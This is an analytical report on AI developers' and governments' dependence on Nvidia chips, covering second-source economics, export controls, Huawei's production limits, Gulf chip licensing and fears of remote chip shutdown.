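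Benchmarks from 2025 were less encouraging. In *KernelBench*, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of 250 tasks. *MultiKernelBench* compared kernels for Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips and found that models did worse on platforms with fewer examples to learn from. Agents have become much stronger since then, so those scores are a poor guide to what they can do now. The difference between platforms may last longer, because programmers have published far more CUDA code than code for Huawei's chips. The same agents also help Nvidia's engineers improve CUDA.

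Cheaper porting matters most to smaller buyers. If switching to another chip cuts computing costs by 20%, a company that spends $100 million a year saves $20 million and can afford a team of specialists to port its software. A company that spends $2 million saves $400,000, which might not pay for one experienced engineer. If an agent can do most of the porting for $50,000, switching is worthwhile for the smaller company too, provided it can get the chips.

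## What dependence costs an AI developer, and what a second source buys

An AI developer that depends on one chip supplier has little power to negotiate prices or delivery dates, and it could lose much of its supply at once. A second source, meaning another supplier whose chips the developer can already use in production, helps with both problems. For most large buyers, the savings on price are probably worth much more than the protection against interruptions.

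### Waiting for chips

When chips are scarce, the supplier decides who gets them first. A developer with no alternative has to wait, rent chips at a high price or scale back its work. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "out of GPUs" and would release its GPT-4.5 model first to subscribers paying $200 a month. Subscribers on the cheaper plan waited about a week.

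Supply still seems tight. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* takes high GPU rental prices as a sign that AI labs can't get all the chips they want. The largest customers also order years ahead. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* in August 2026, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by about July 2028. A startup that needs 5,000 chips next year has to compete for the chips left after such orders.

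A developer can also lose its place in the queue for chips if its site is late. In October 2026, the analyst Nick Patience asked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, about Europe's energy problems. Huang answered that Nvidia's architecture is the same everywhere, so if one site is delayed, the chips go to another. This is efficient for Nvidia, but a developer whose power connection comes six months late may wait more than six months for its chips.

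### Paying for them

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, was 74.8% in the quarter ended October 25, 2026. If that average applies to AI systems, hardware that a developer buys for $10 billion costs Nvidia about $2.5 billion. The same hardware would sell for $5.6 billion at the roughly 55% margin of Nvidia's closest competitor.

The $4.4 billion difference is the most the developer could be paying for lack of competition. Some of it pays for better software and networking, which a cheaper competitor might not match. Research spending explains little of it, since Nvidia's total operating expenses, including research, were only 8% of revenue.

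Nvidia's margin may soon fall. The company forecasts 71% to 72% for the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer, and Shilov reports that rising costs have led it to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. A lower margin would mean that Nvidia was absorbing part of the cost increase. Customers without another supplier have little power to refuse price increases that cover the rest.

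### When the supplier is also an investor

Nvidia finances many of the companies that buy its chips. In November 2025, it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia hardware. In February 2026, it agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts Nvidia's total holdings in its customers at $101 billion. According to a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call in Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic should deepen technical ties and extend the reach of CUDA, as well as bring a financial return.

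Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* describes the largest single arrangement, which is for a data center campus in Ohio. OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity there for 20 years. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of support for the land, power and buildings, in phases that start in fiscal 2029. The amount Nvidia could owe falls as OpenAI pays its rent. In return for the guarantee, the campus will contain only Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment there to include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, or $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including associated equipment.

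OpenAI gets a site that it might not have been able to finance alone. Nvidia says many AI companies are "growing faster than their balance sheets" can support, and a guarantee from a company that earned $65.3 billion last quarter should reassure any lender. But OpenAI loses flexibility, because a 20-year lease outlasts several generations of chips. If AMD's chips or OpenAI's own become much cheaper in 2033, OpenAI will have to install most of them elsewhere.

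Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia also helps smaller customers by guaranteeing some neoclouds (young cloud companies specializing in AI) payment for a minimum share of a data center. Nvidia also gave certain large customers longer to pay, which raised its average wait for payment from 45 days to 60 in one quarter.

Under these arrangements, if Nvidia's finances worsened, a developer could find its chips, its credit and one of its shareholders in trouble at the same time. Nvidia expects AI labs to provide about a quarter of its business next year, so it also suffers if they do badly. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, calls that risk limited because the hardware is "fungible" and can go to another customer if a partner changes its plans. That would do little to help the partner, whose chips might go to a competitor.

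In 2024, Bloomberg reported that US antitrust officials were concerned that Nvidia penalized customers who also bought rival chips. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit. OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted investment from Nvidia while ordering very large numbers of chips from its rivals, so an investment from Nvidia doesn't guarantee that a company will buy only Nvidia chips.

### What the supplier learns

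Nvidia often learns more about a customer than the size, place and date of its order. Before guaranteeing a lease, it presumably examines the site and the tenant's ability to pay. Some of its agreements with AI clouds give it a share of the clouds' revenue from their own customers, so it can follow how their business is doing. Its engineers also help developers tune models for its chips, which is hard without knowing something about how the models work.

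One of Nvidia's forecasts suggests how much it knows about its customers' plans. In August, it predicted that the five largest American cloud companies would spend $1.3 trillion on equipment and buildings in 2027. Morningstar thought the market had been expecting $1.0 trillion or less. Nvidia has an incentive to be optimistic about its customers' budgets, but it also sees orders that outside analysts don't.

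Nvidia develops its own family of models, Nemotron, and could use what it learns about its customers to compete with them, though no public case shows that it has. A second source may make this risk worse, because Google and Amazon compete with AI developers more directly than Nvidia does. When Anthropic orders a million TPUs from Google, which makes the rival Gemini models, Google learns how much computing power Anthropic thinks it will need.

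Developers can withhold some information from their chip supplier. To get help with a slow program, they can give the supplier's engineers a test version with the same array sizes as the real model but random weights. They can also rent chips through a cloud company, though the cloud company then learns their plans instead.

### One flaw in every machine

A developer that runs everything on one kind of chip can have the same weakness in every server. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs use a server's GPUs. An attacker renting part of a server could escape the isolation with a three-line file and take control of the whole machine, including other customers' data and models. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had the vulnerable software. Nvidia issued a fix, but a developer with no other chips had to keep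 using the affected machines until it updated them.

Hardware defects can also delay a whole generation of chips. In 2024, a design flaw in Nvidia's Blackwell reduced the number of usable chips from each wafer. The Information reported a delay of at least three months, and Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, later said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault. Customers who had planned their next data centers around Blackwell had to wait or buy more of the previous generation.

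A second type of chip lets the developer move its most sensitive work while it repairs the first. The second type also brings its own flaws, like the TPU compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, and gives the developer's security staff two sets of software to monitor.

### Moonshot and the remote-access rule

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, rents its computing power and prefers providers outside China. The November 2026 control on remote access could therefore cut it off from much of its hardware. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major models and expects the gap to double if it loses its rented Nvidia chips entirely. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to a Reuters report of November 26 that cited unnamed people familiar with the company. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027.

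This is an anonymous account of an internal forecast. The report also cites as a cause American efforts to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. So even if the forecast is right, the chip rule may not account for all of the delay.

Other reports support the idea that Moonshot is short of chips. In July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). In early November, it was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European neoclouds (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Bloomberg also reported on documents about a deal to rent 32 servers of Nvidia's banned B300 chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot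 AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, far too few to replace a large overseas supply.

A second American supplier would not have protected Moonshot, because the rule covers AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. Moonshot would need chips outside US control. Its competitor DeepSeek has gone further toward using such chips. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* reports that DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model, released in April 2026, with Huawei chips. But Chinese chips may be hard to get, because every Chinese developer that loses access to American chips will want them at the same time. Z.AI, another Chinese company, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November and may now not release it by the end of the year.

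### Nvidia loses its chief executive

An AI developer that buys all its chips from one supplier is exposed to that supplier's shortages, price increases and delays. New export controls can also cut off the chips it planned to use. A second supplier gives the developer more bargaining power and may let it keep working when the first can't deliver. The protection is limited if both suppliers rely on the same manufacturer, such as TSMC, or if the same export rules cover both companies' chips. Switching also takes engineering work, because software tuned for one chip often has to be adapted and tested on another. A second supplier is therefore most useful if the developer has already run its workloads on that supplier's chips before a disruption.

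Nvidia's shares fell more than 12% in early trading that day, putting the company on course to lose about $500 billion in value, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a fall of as much as 10%, on top of about $600 billion lost since the board announced an investigation a few days earlier. Both percentages describe moments during the day, so they don't necessarily conflict.

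Nvidia's new board chair, Harvey Jones, said he expected operations, customer commitments and product plans "to continue without interruption." Five days later, the company reported quarterly results and raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%. Its shares rose more than 4% in late trading (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

Nvidia has announced no change to its deliveries or products because of Huang's resignation. Its new Vera Rubin systems are shipping to five cloud companies, and it still plans to follow them with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Kress said that supply agreements extend to the end of the decade and that customers and suppliers are "100% behind us." But the quarter had ended before Huang left, as Kerravala (2026) points out in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen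 Huang*, so its results can't show how the company does without him. The higher forecast is somewhat better evidence, although it comes from managers who badly needed to reassure investors.

The longer-term worry is capacity, because Huang personally negotiated with suppliers and decided how boldly to order. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA CEO Exit Puts Asian Chip Supplier Capacity in Focus* (2026) cites an executive at a Taiwanese supplier who told Reuters that a successor might secure less capacity. Ryan Fedasiuk, a policy researcher, expected little effect on TSMC. Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager at ClearBridge Investments, said the risk lay in execution, because Huang had been "the chief conductor of an extraordinarily complex system." If the executive and Feldman are right to worry, customers would notice in 2028 or later, when Nvidia will be delivering chips that Huang's successor decided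 to order.

### How the leading developers have diversified

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use chips from more than one designer. Developers and suppliers usually announce the size of their chip deals in gigawatts, meaning the electrical power of the data centers that will contain the chips. The figures are often maximums that take years to reach.

| Developer | Supplier | Agreement | Delivered or due |
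|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, with more than $100 billion in spending over ten years (April 2026) | Nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running in one project by October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Google | Up to 1 million TPUs (October 2025), then several more gigawatts (April 2026) | More than 1 gigawatt due in 2026, and the later capacity from 2027 |
| Anthropic | Nvidia, through Microsoft | $30 billion of computing, up to 1 gigawatt (November 2025) | No public count of chips |
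| OpenAI | AMD | 6 gigawatts (October 2025) | First gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs (October 2025) | Due to finish by the end of 2029 |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | 750 megawatts, worth more than $10 billion (January 2026) | A coding model running on the chips since February 2026 |

Anthropic has gone furthest in using several suppliers at once. It was already using large numbers of Amazon's and Google's chips before it signed its Nvidia deal with Microsoft. Its independence is limited because Amazon and Google are also major shareholders and sell competing models.

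OpenAI's two largest alternatives to Nvidia are further behind. AMD said it expected each gigawatt to bring in at least $10 billion, but its whole data center business took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it can't have delivered the whole first gigawatt by the end of September. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in December 2025 not to expect much from the OpenAI deal in 2026 and pointed to 2027 through 2029. OpenAI will therefore depend mainly on Nvidia for some time.

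Google started earliest and has used its own chips, called TPUs, in its data centers since 2015. It trains its Gemini models on them, rents them to outside developers, and has begun to supply them for use outside Google. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU systems through Broadcom, about half of them for delivery in late 2026. The Information reported in February 2026 that Meta had agreed to rent TPUs in a deal worth billions of dollars. Google still buys Nvidia's chips for cloud customers who want them, and Google Cloud was among the first to receive Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

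New suppliers have offered a lot to win these customers. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installs more chips and AMD's share price rises. At $200 a share, roughly the price after the announcement, all 160 million would be worth $32 billion. OpenAI can buy the last of the shares only if the price reaches $600, so the discount could end up much larger or much smaller than $32 billion.

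The threat of switching suppliers can also save a buyer money. SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia computers without installing any of Google's TPUs, because competition from Google had pushed Nvidia to offer it better terms. SemiAnalysis counted Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a kind of rebate, which is generous because OpenAI gave up shares in exchange. But even a third of that saving would be worth billions of dollars to a large buyer.

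### Working out whether a second source pays

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia chips. Each year, there is a 5% chance that something will cut its deliveries by 40% for six months. On average, it can expect to miss:

$10 billion × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.5 = $100 million of deliveries a year

The average understates the loss in a year with a disruption. Under these assumptions, the developer has a 40% chance of at least one disruption in ten years, and each would cost it $2 billion worth of chips, or 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs at Nvidia's figures for the Ohio campus.

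If the developer moves 30% of its spending to a second supplier with the same risk of disruption, its expected loss stays at $100 million, because 5% of the two smaller orders combined equals 5% of the original order. Losses become more frequent but smaller. If the main supplier fails, the developer goes without $1.4 billion of chips instead of $2 billion.

The expected loss falls only if the developer can get extra chips from the supplier that is still delivering. We assume that it can replace half of the missing chips, which saves an average of $50 million a year. We also assume that 200 engineers keep its software working on the second type of chip, at $750,000 each, or $150 million a year. The table starts from these assumptions and changes them a few at a time, with all figures in millions of dollars a year.

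| Case | Lost deliveries avoided | Savings on price | Engineering cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 50 | 0 | 150 | −100 |
| Second supplier is 5% cheaper | 50 | 150 | 150 | +50 |
| Second supplier is 5% cheaper, but half of all disruptions hit both suppliers | 25 | 150 | 150 | +25 |
| Second supplier is 5% cheaper, and coding agents halve the engineering cost | 50 | 150 | 75 | +125 |
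| Main supplier cuts its price by 5% to keep the rest of the business | 50 | 350 | 150 | +250 |
| No discount, but the yearly chance of disruption is 20% | 200 | 0 | 150 | +50 |
| No discount, but each missing dollar of chips does $3 of harm | 150 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Developer spends only $500 million, the second supplier is 5% cheaper, and engineering costs $30 million | 2.5 | 7.5 | 30 | −20 |

Without a discount, the second source pays for itself only if the yearly chance of disruption is above 15%. At the original 5% chance, the second supplier has to be at least 3.3% cheaper. That is a small discount compared with AMD's shares for OpenAI or the savings that SemiAnalysis described. But the developer has to measure the discount per unit of useful work, because a chip that costs 10% less and runs the developer's programs 15% slower is more expensive for the same work.

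The harm from missing chips is hard to estimate. A developer usually doesn't pay for chips that never arrive, so $100 million of missing deliveries could cost it much less than $100 million if it has spare capacity. The same shortfall could cost several times as much if the developer has to turn away customers, as Moonshot did when it paused subscriptions, or release a model months after a competitor.

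The 5% is also little more than a guess. The Blackwell delay was long enough to do harm, but customers could still buy older chips. Huang's resignation has not interrupted deliveries so far. Chinese developers have lost access to American chips several times since 2022, so for them 5% a year would be far too low. For a large American developer, an event this severe would probably have to involve Taiwan, and most second sources would then fail too.

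### When one supplier is the better choice

A second source would help little if TSMC's factories stopped, because the main American suppliers all rely on them. Memory could also limit what a second source can supply. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July 2026, mainly to secure memory for the next few years. If Nvidia's deliveries failed for some other reason, AMD might not find enough memory to make up the difference, and every other Nvidia customer would be asking AMD for chips too.

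Assigning engineers to a second platform also has an opportunity cost beyond their salaries. If the 200 engineers could instead make the existing $10 billion of chips 1.5% more efficient by improving code for Nvidia's hardware, the developer would forgo $150 million a year, as much as the whole cost of the second platform in this example. The loss could be larger for a small team rushing to finish a model, because its best programmers are often the only ones who can do either job.

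A developer with one supplier can move work between any of its machines. It can usually find staff who already know the software, and it can rent more of the same chips from dozens of cloud companies. That protects it against the failure of a data center or cloud, a more common problem than the failure of Nvidia. It can also buy in larger volumes and may get chips earlier. Some of Nvidia's customers can't build without a financial guarantee, and for them the supplier's backing could be worth more than a discount from a competitor.

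Small developers have the strongest reason to stay with one supplier. In the example, with a 5% discount and $150 million in engineering costs, a developer would have to spend $7.5 billion a year to break even on adding a second supplier. If the second platform costs $30 million a year to support, the break-even point falls to $1.5 billion. Coding agents are likely to lower it further.

Many developers could take a cheaper middle course by keeping one important model running on rented TPUs or Trainium chips and sending a small share of their customers' requests there. They would learn what it costs to port their software and have current prices to use in negotiations with Nvidia. In a disruption, they could expand on the second platform within weeks if it had spare chips. A port that nobody uses in production is worth much less, because the model and the chip's software change every few months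 and the port soon stops working.

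## What dependence means for governments

Governments depend on the same few chip suppliers as AI developers, but some governments can also decide who may buy the chips. The United States can use Nvidia's dominance to keep computing power from other countries, which gives it a stake in Nvidia's success. China is trying to replace Nvidia's chips before it can make enough of its own. Most other countries need an American company to sell them chips and the US government to permit the sale.

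### How concentration helps the United States and exposes it

A country can withhold a product effectively if few companies sell it and buyers have no good substitute. AI chips met both conditions in October 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the first controls blocked leading American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling high-end AI chips to China. Withholding steel in the same way would have required the cooperation of producers in dozens of countries.

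Officials can also restrict a chip without writing a rule, as they did with the H20 in an April 2025 notice to Nvidia. According to Nvidia, the notice covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two.

The same position helps Washington bargain with its allies. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists exemptions for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopt similar controls. Both have leading makers of chipmaking equipment, so without their cooperation, Chinese foundries could buy abroad much of what American companies can't sell them.

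This leverage lasts only while buyers lack a substitute, and using it gives them more reason to look for one. Rhodium Group, a research firm, called the October 2023 rules a "big bet" that time and innovation would favor the United States even as China tried to replace American technology.

The government is also financially exposed to Nvidia. The company recorded $11.8 billion in income tax expense for the quarter that ended in July 2026, some of which may go to other countries. It also held $99 billion of investments in companies connected to its business, including AI developers that use its chips. If Nvidia ran into serious trouble, tax receipts and funding for AI companies could fall at the same time as the supply of chips.

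Nvidia's size makes it hard to punish. BIS could ban a small exporter with little effect on the market, but a ban on Nvidia would also hurt allied governments and the overseas data centers of American companies. Officials have so far pressed the company to reform itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to know who at Nvidia was aware of possible compliance failures, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the compliance teams now answer directly to Kress and that a new board committee will add oversight.

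Nvidia also lobbies the officials who control its exports. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the decision to allow H200 sales followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. The decision also followed a summit between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, so it is hard to know how much the lobbying mattered.

### The government's share of sales to China

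The US government has twice tried to take a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue. In August 2025, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. Later that month, Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation to put this into effect, Fortune (2025) reported. By late October, Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20s under its new licenses, according to Game Industry Library (2025). A 15% share of that would have been about $7.5 million, but Nvidia's general counsel later testified that the company paid nothing.

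The plan was also legally weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on exporters that the government had defended as a user fee. ECRA also bans license fees. Nvidia could have challenged the 15% payment in court, but it had little reason to, because paying allowed it to sell its chips.

The 25% charge on the H200 avoids some of these problems because it is an import duty, which Nvidia owes when the chips enter the United States for testing. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the cost on to customers. If the H200 earned Nvidia's average gross margin of 75%, a duty on the full selling price would reduce that margin to 50%, which is still very profitable.

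Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200 and related chips to China last quarter. If customs officials valued them at their selling price, the duty would have come to about $600 million. If all of the nearly 580,000 H200s that BIS had approved had been sold at $25,000 to $30,000 each, the duty would have been $3.6 billion to $4.3 billion.

These sums are small for the federal government, so revenue alone probably doesn't explain the policy. But the duty gives the government a financial reason to approve a sale that security officials might oppose. It may also lead allies to doubt that the limits are about security, which would make it harder to persuade them to give up their own sales.

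### How China turned away from Nvidia

Nvidia made the H20 to comply with the October 2023 limits, and Chinese companies bought it in large numbers. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the April 2025 license requirement took effect, according to The Decoder. It gave up another $2.5 billion in planned shipments and wrote off $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. Huang said Nvidia could not weaken the Hopper design any further to comply.

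In July 2025, the Trump administration reversed itself and said it would license the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on television that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack." The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that regulators began discouraging purchases.

At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. It says the regulator's questions followed American bills that would require special features in its chips, and that the questions discouraged customers from buying. The bills, which were intended to stop smuggling, may therefore have helped stop legal sales too. Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers that quarter, Fortune reported, though Kress thought it could sell up to $5 billion worth the next quarter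 if political tensions eased.

In September, China's antitrust regulator issued a preliminary finding against Nvidia over its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company. China had approved the deal on the condition that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly. The regulator found that Nvidia had discriminated against them by offering weaker chips, which Nvidia says it did to comply with American export controls. On this reading, Nvidia could not obey both governments and keep selling in China.

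China also appears to be using the case as leverage in trade negotiations. After talks in the fall of 2025, the White House said China would take steps to end its investigations of American chip companies. Nvidia still listed the Mellanox finding as a risk in August 2026.

Beijing then restricted purchases more directly. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centers had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

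Chinese officials have been less strict about the H200, which is useful for training. In July 2026, officials told several companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to favor Chinese chips for inference, which means running finished models. This division is sensible because inference is easier to spread over weaker chips.

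### Why Nvidia stopped shipping the H200

Kress announced on November 17, 2026, that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's import limits are probably part of the explanation. AsiaOne cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Nvidia would have little reason to send more if the chips couldn't enter the mainland.

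However, that number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in its latest quarter and less than $0.9 billion in the one before. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips as sold, other companies may have shipped them, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

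The timing suggests politics mattered too. Huang had resigned five days before the halt, and BIS had just issued its remote-access rule. Nvidia announced its new board committee the same day it halted sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Several Chinese companies had recently obtained about 10,000 H200s each, so Nvidia apparently gave up some sales that both governments would have allowed. A company under investigation for its Chinese sales might well do that to avoid further trouble.

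Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export without a license. The orders are worth more than $35 billion at list prices, nearly 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper chips in its latest quarter, although Nvidia may not deliver all of the cards.

### What Huawei and other Chinese companies can make

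Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that the two Chinese designers are set to dominate the country's AI server market. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). This table compares them with Nvidia's chips, using the specifications that Huawei announced in September 2025:

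| Chip | Available from | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,800 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 (planned) | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | 2027 (planned) | 16,000 | 9,600 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

Huawei's Ascend 960 would roughly match Nvidia's H200 in arithmetic and have twice its memory bandwidth. Huawei originally planned to release it at the end of 2027, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version will now come three quarters earlier. By then, Nvidia will be selling chips two generations newer than the H200.

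Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips and has about 1.7 times the peak computing power of Nvidia's 72-GPU system. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system uses nearly four times as much electricity. This is a smaller drawback in China, which has been adding power plants quickly, than in the United States, where data centers can wait years for a grid connection.

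Production is a bigger problem. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. If it used them all in 910Cs, which have two dies each, it would have 800,000 chips:

800,000 × 12,800 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents

DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to ship 7.7 million high-end chips in 2026. If those chips averaged the speed of a B200, Huawei's output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. According to Peddie, Huawei admits that supply can't keep up with demand.

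High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is one of the main shortages. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese memory maker produces it in volume yet, though Huawei now ships its own version without saying who makes it. China stockpiled HBM before the restriction. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated the stockpile at about 13 million stacks, enough for roughly 1.6 million 910Cs. According to the Russian technology site CNews, rising memory costs have raised the price of Chinese AI chips by as much as 50% in two months.

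The other bottleneck is the foundry. Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, which can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and has to print fine circuits with older equipment. This takes more steps and tends to produce more defective chips. Huawei also obtained dies from TSMC through the Sophgo orders, and CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of them. Part of China's apparent progress in domestic chips therefore came from a failure of the controls.

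### Countries that need a company and a license

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can afford large numbers of advanced chips, but they need American permission to buy them. In May 2025, Washington and the UAE announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

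Washington granted permission more slowly. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the export of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and the same amount to Humain, its Saudi counterpart. The UAE's allocation was 7% of the reported annual figure. Both companies had to accept security and reporting requirements. The UAE had also promised to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. By releasing chips in stages, Washington can keep asking for such concessions.

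A government that dislikes these terms can't easily turn to Huawei, which has few chips to spare. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Later that month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips in a national AI project, but her office retracted the statement a day later.

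Malaysia has tried to show that it takes diversion seriously. Since July 2025, it has required companies to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice before they export American AI chips or send them through the country. Even so, Malaysia is on the list of five countries that have needed licenses since November 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), the rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence for choosing them. A government therefore can't tell what it would have to do to get off the list. Even Singapore, which has publicly defended its record, has no obvious way to refuse the terms and still get the chips.

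Countries in the European Union can mostly buy chips without a license for now, but they have seen how quickly this could change. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given only 10 of the 27 member states easy access to chips. Poland, which was not among the 10, objected, and the European Commission complained that the rule would divide the EU's single market.

The EU plans to build "AI gigafactories," data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) puts the program at €30 billion and describes it as mostly unfunded. Gigafactories would give European researchers and companies computing power under European law, but they would do little to reduce dependence on chip suppliers, because Europe has no comparable accelerator of its own in mass production. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer when it opened in Germany in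 2025, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

### Could the United States switch the chips off?

Some governments fear that Washington could disable chips they have already bought. A remote "kill switch" would need code that can stop the chip and a way for a command to reach that code. Nvidia denies that its data center chips contain such code, and nobody has publicly shown that they do.

An owner can block outside commands by keeping the machines off the internet. This defense would fail if a chip were designed to stop unless it regularly received a new permit. But customers already run Nvidia chips on isolated networks, and there are no public reports of chips shutting down for lack of contact with Nvidia.

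Outsiders can't completely rule out hidden code. A B200 has 208 billion transistors, and much of the firmware that controls it is secret. The chip accepts only firmware with Nvidia's digital signature, so Nvidia could in principle send an update that disabled it. A cautious owner could test each update on a few machines first, or refuse it and miss any security fixes it contains.

Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which divides a chip among several users, already reduces performance if it can't obtain a valid license. This affects only customers who use that product, but it shows that the technique works. Nvidia also warns investors that governments could require "throttling mechanisms" to impair chips used in an unauthorized place or way. The company opposes such a requirement.

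A country that lost access to spare parts would lose computing power gradually. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and over 54 days, faulty GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault each year. If no one could repair or replace them, about three-quarters would still work after three years.

Cloud services are much easier to cut off. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court. A government that rents its computing power from an American company should worry more about a suspended account than about a secret off switch in the hardware.

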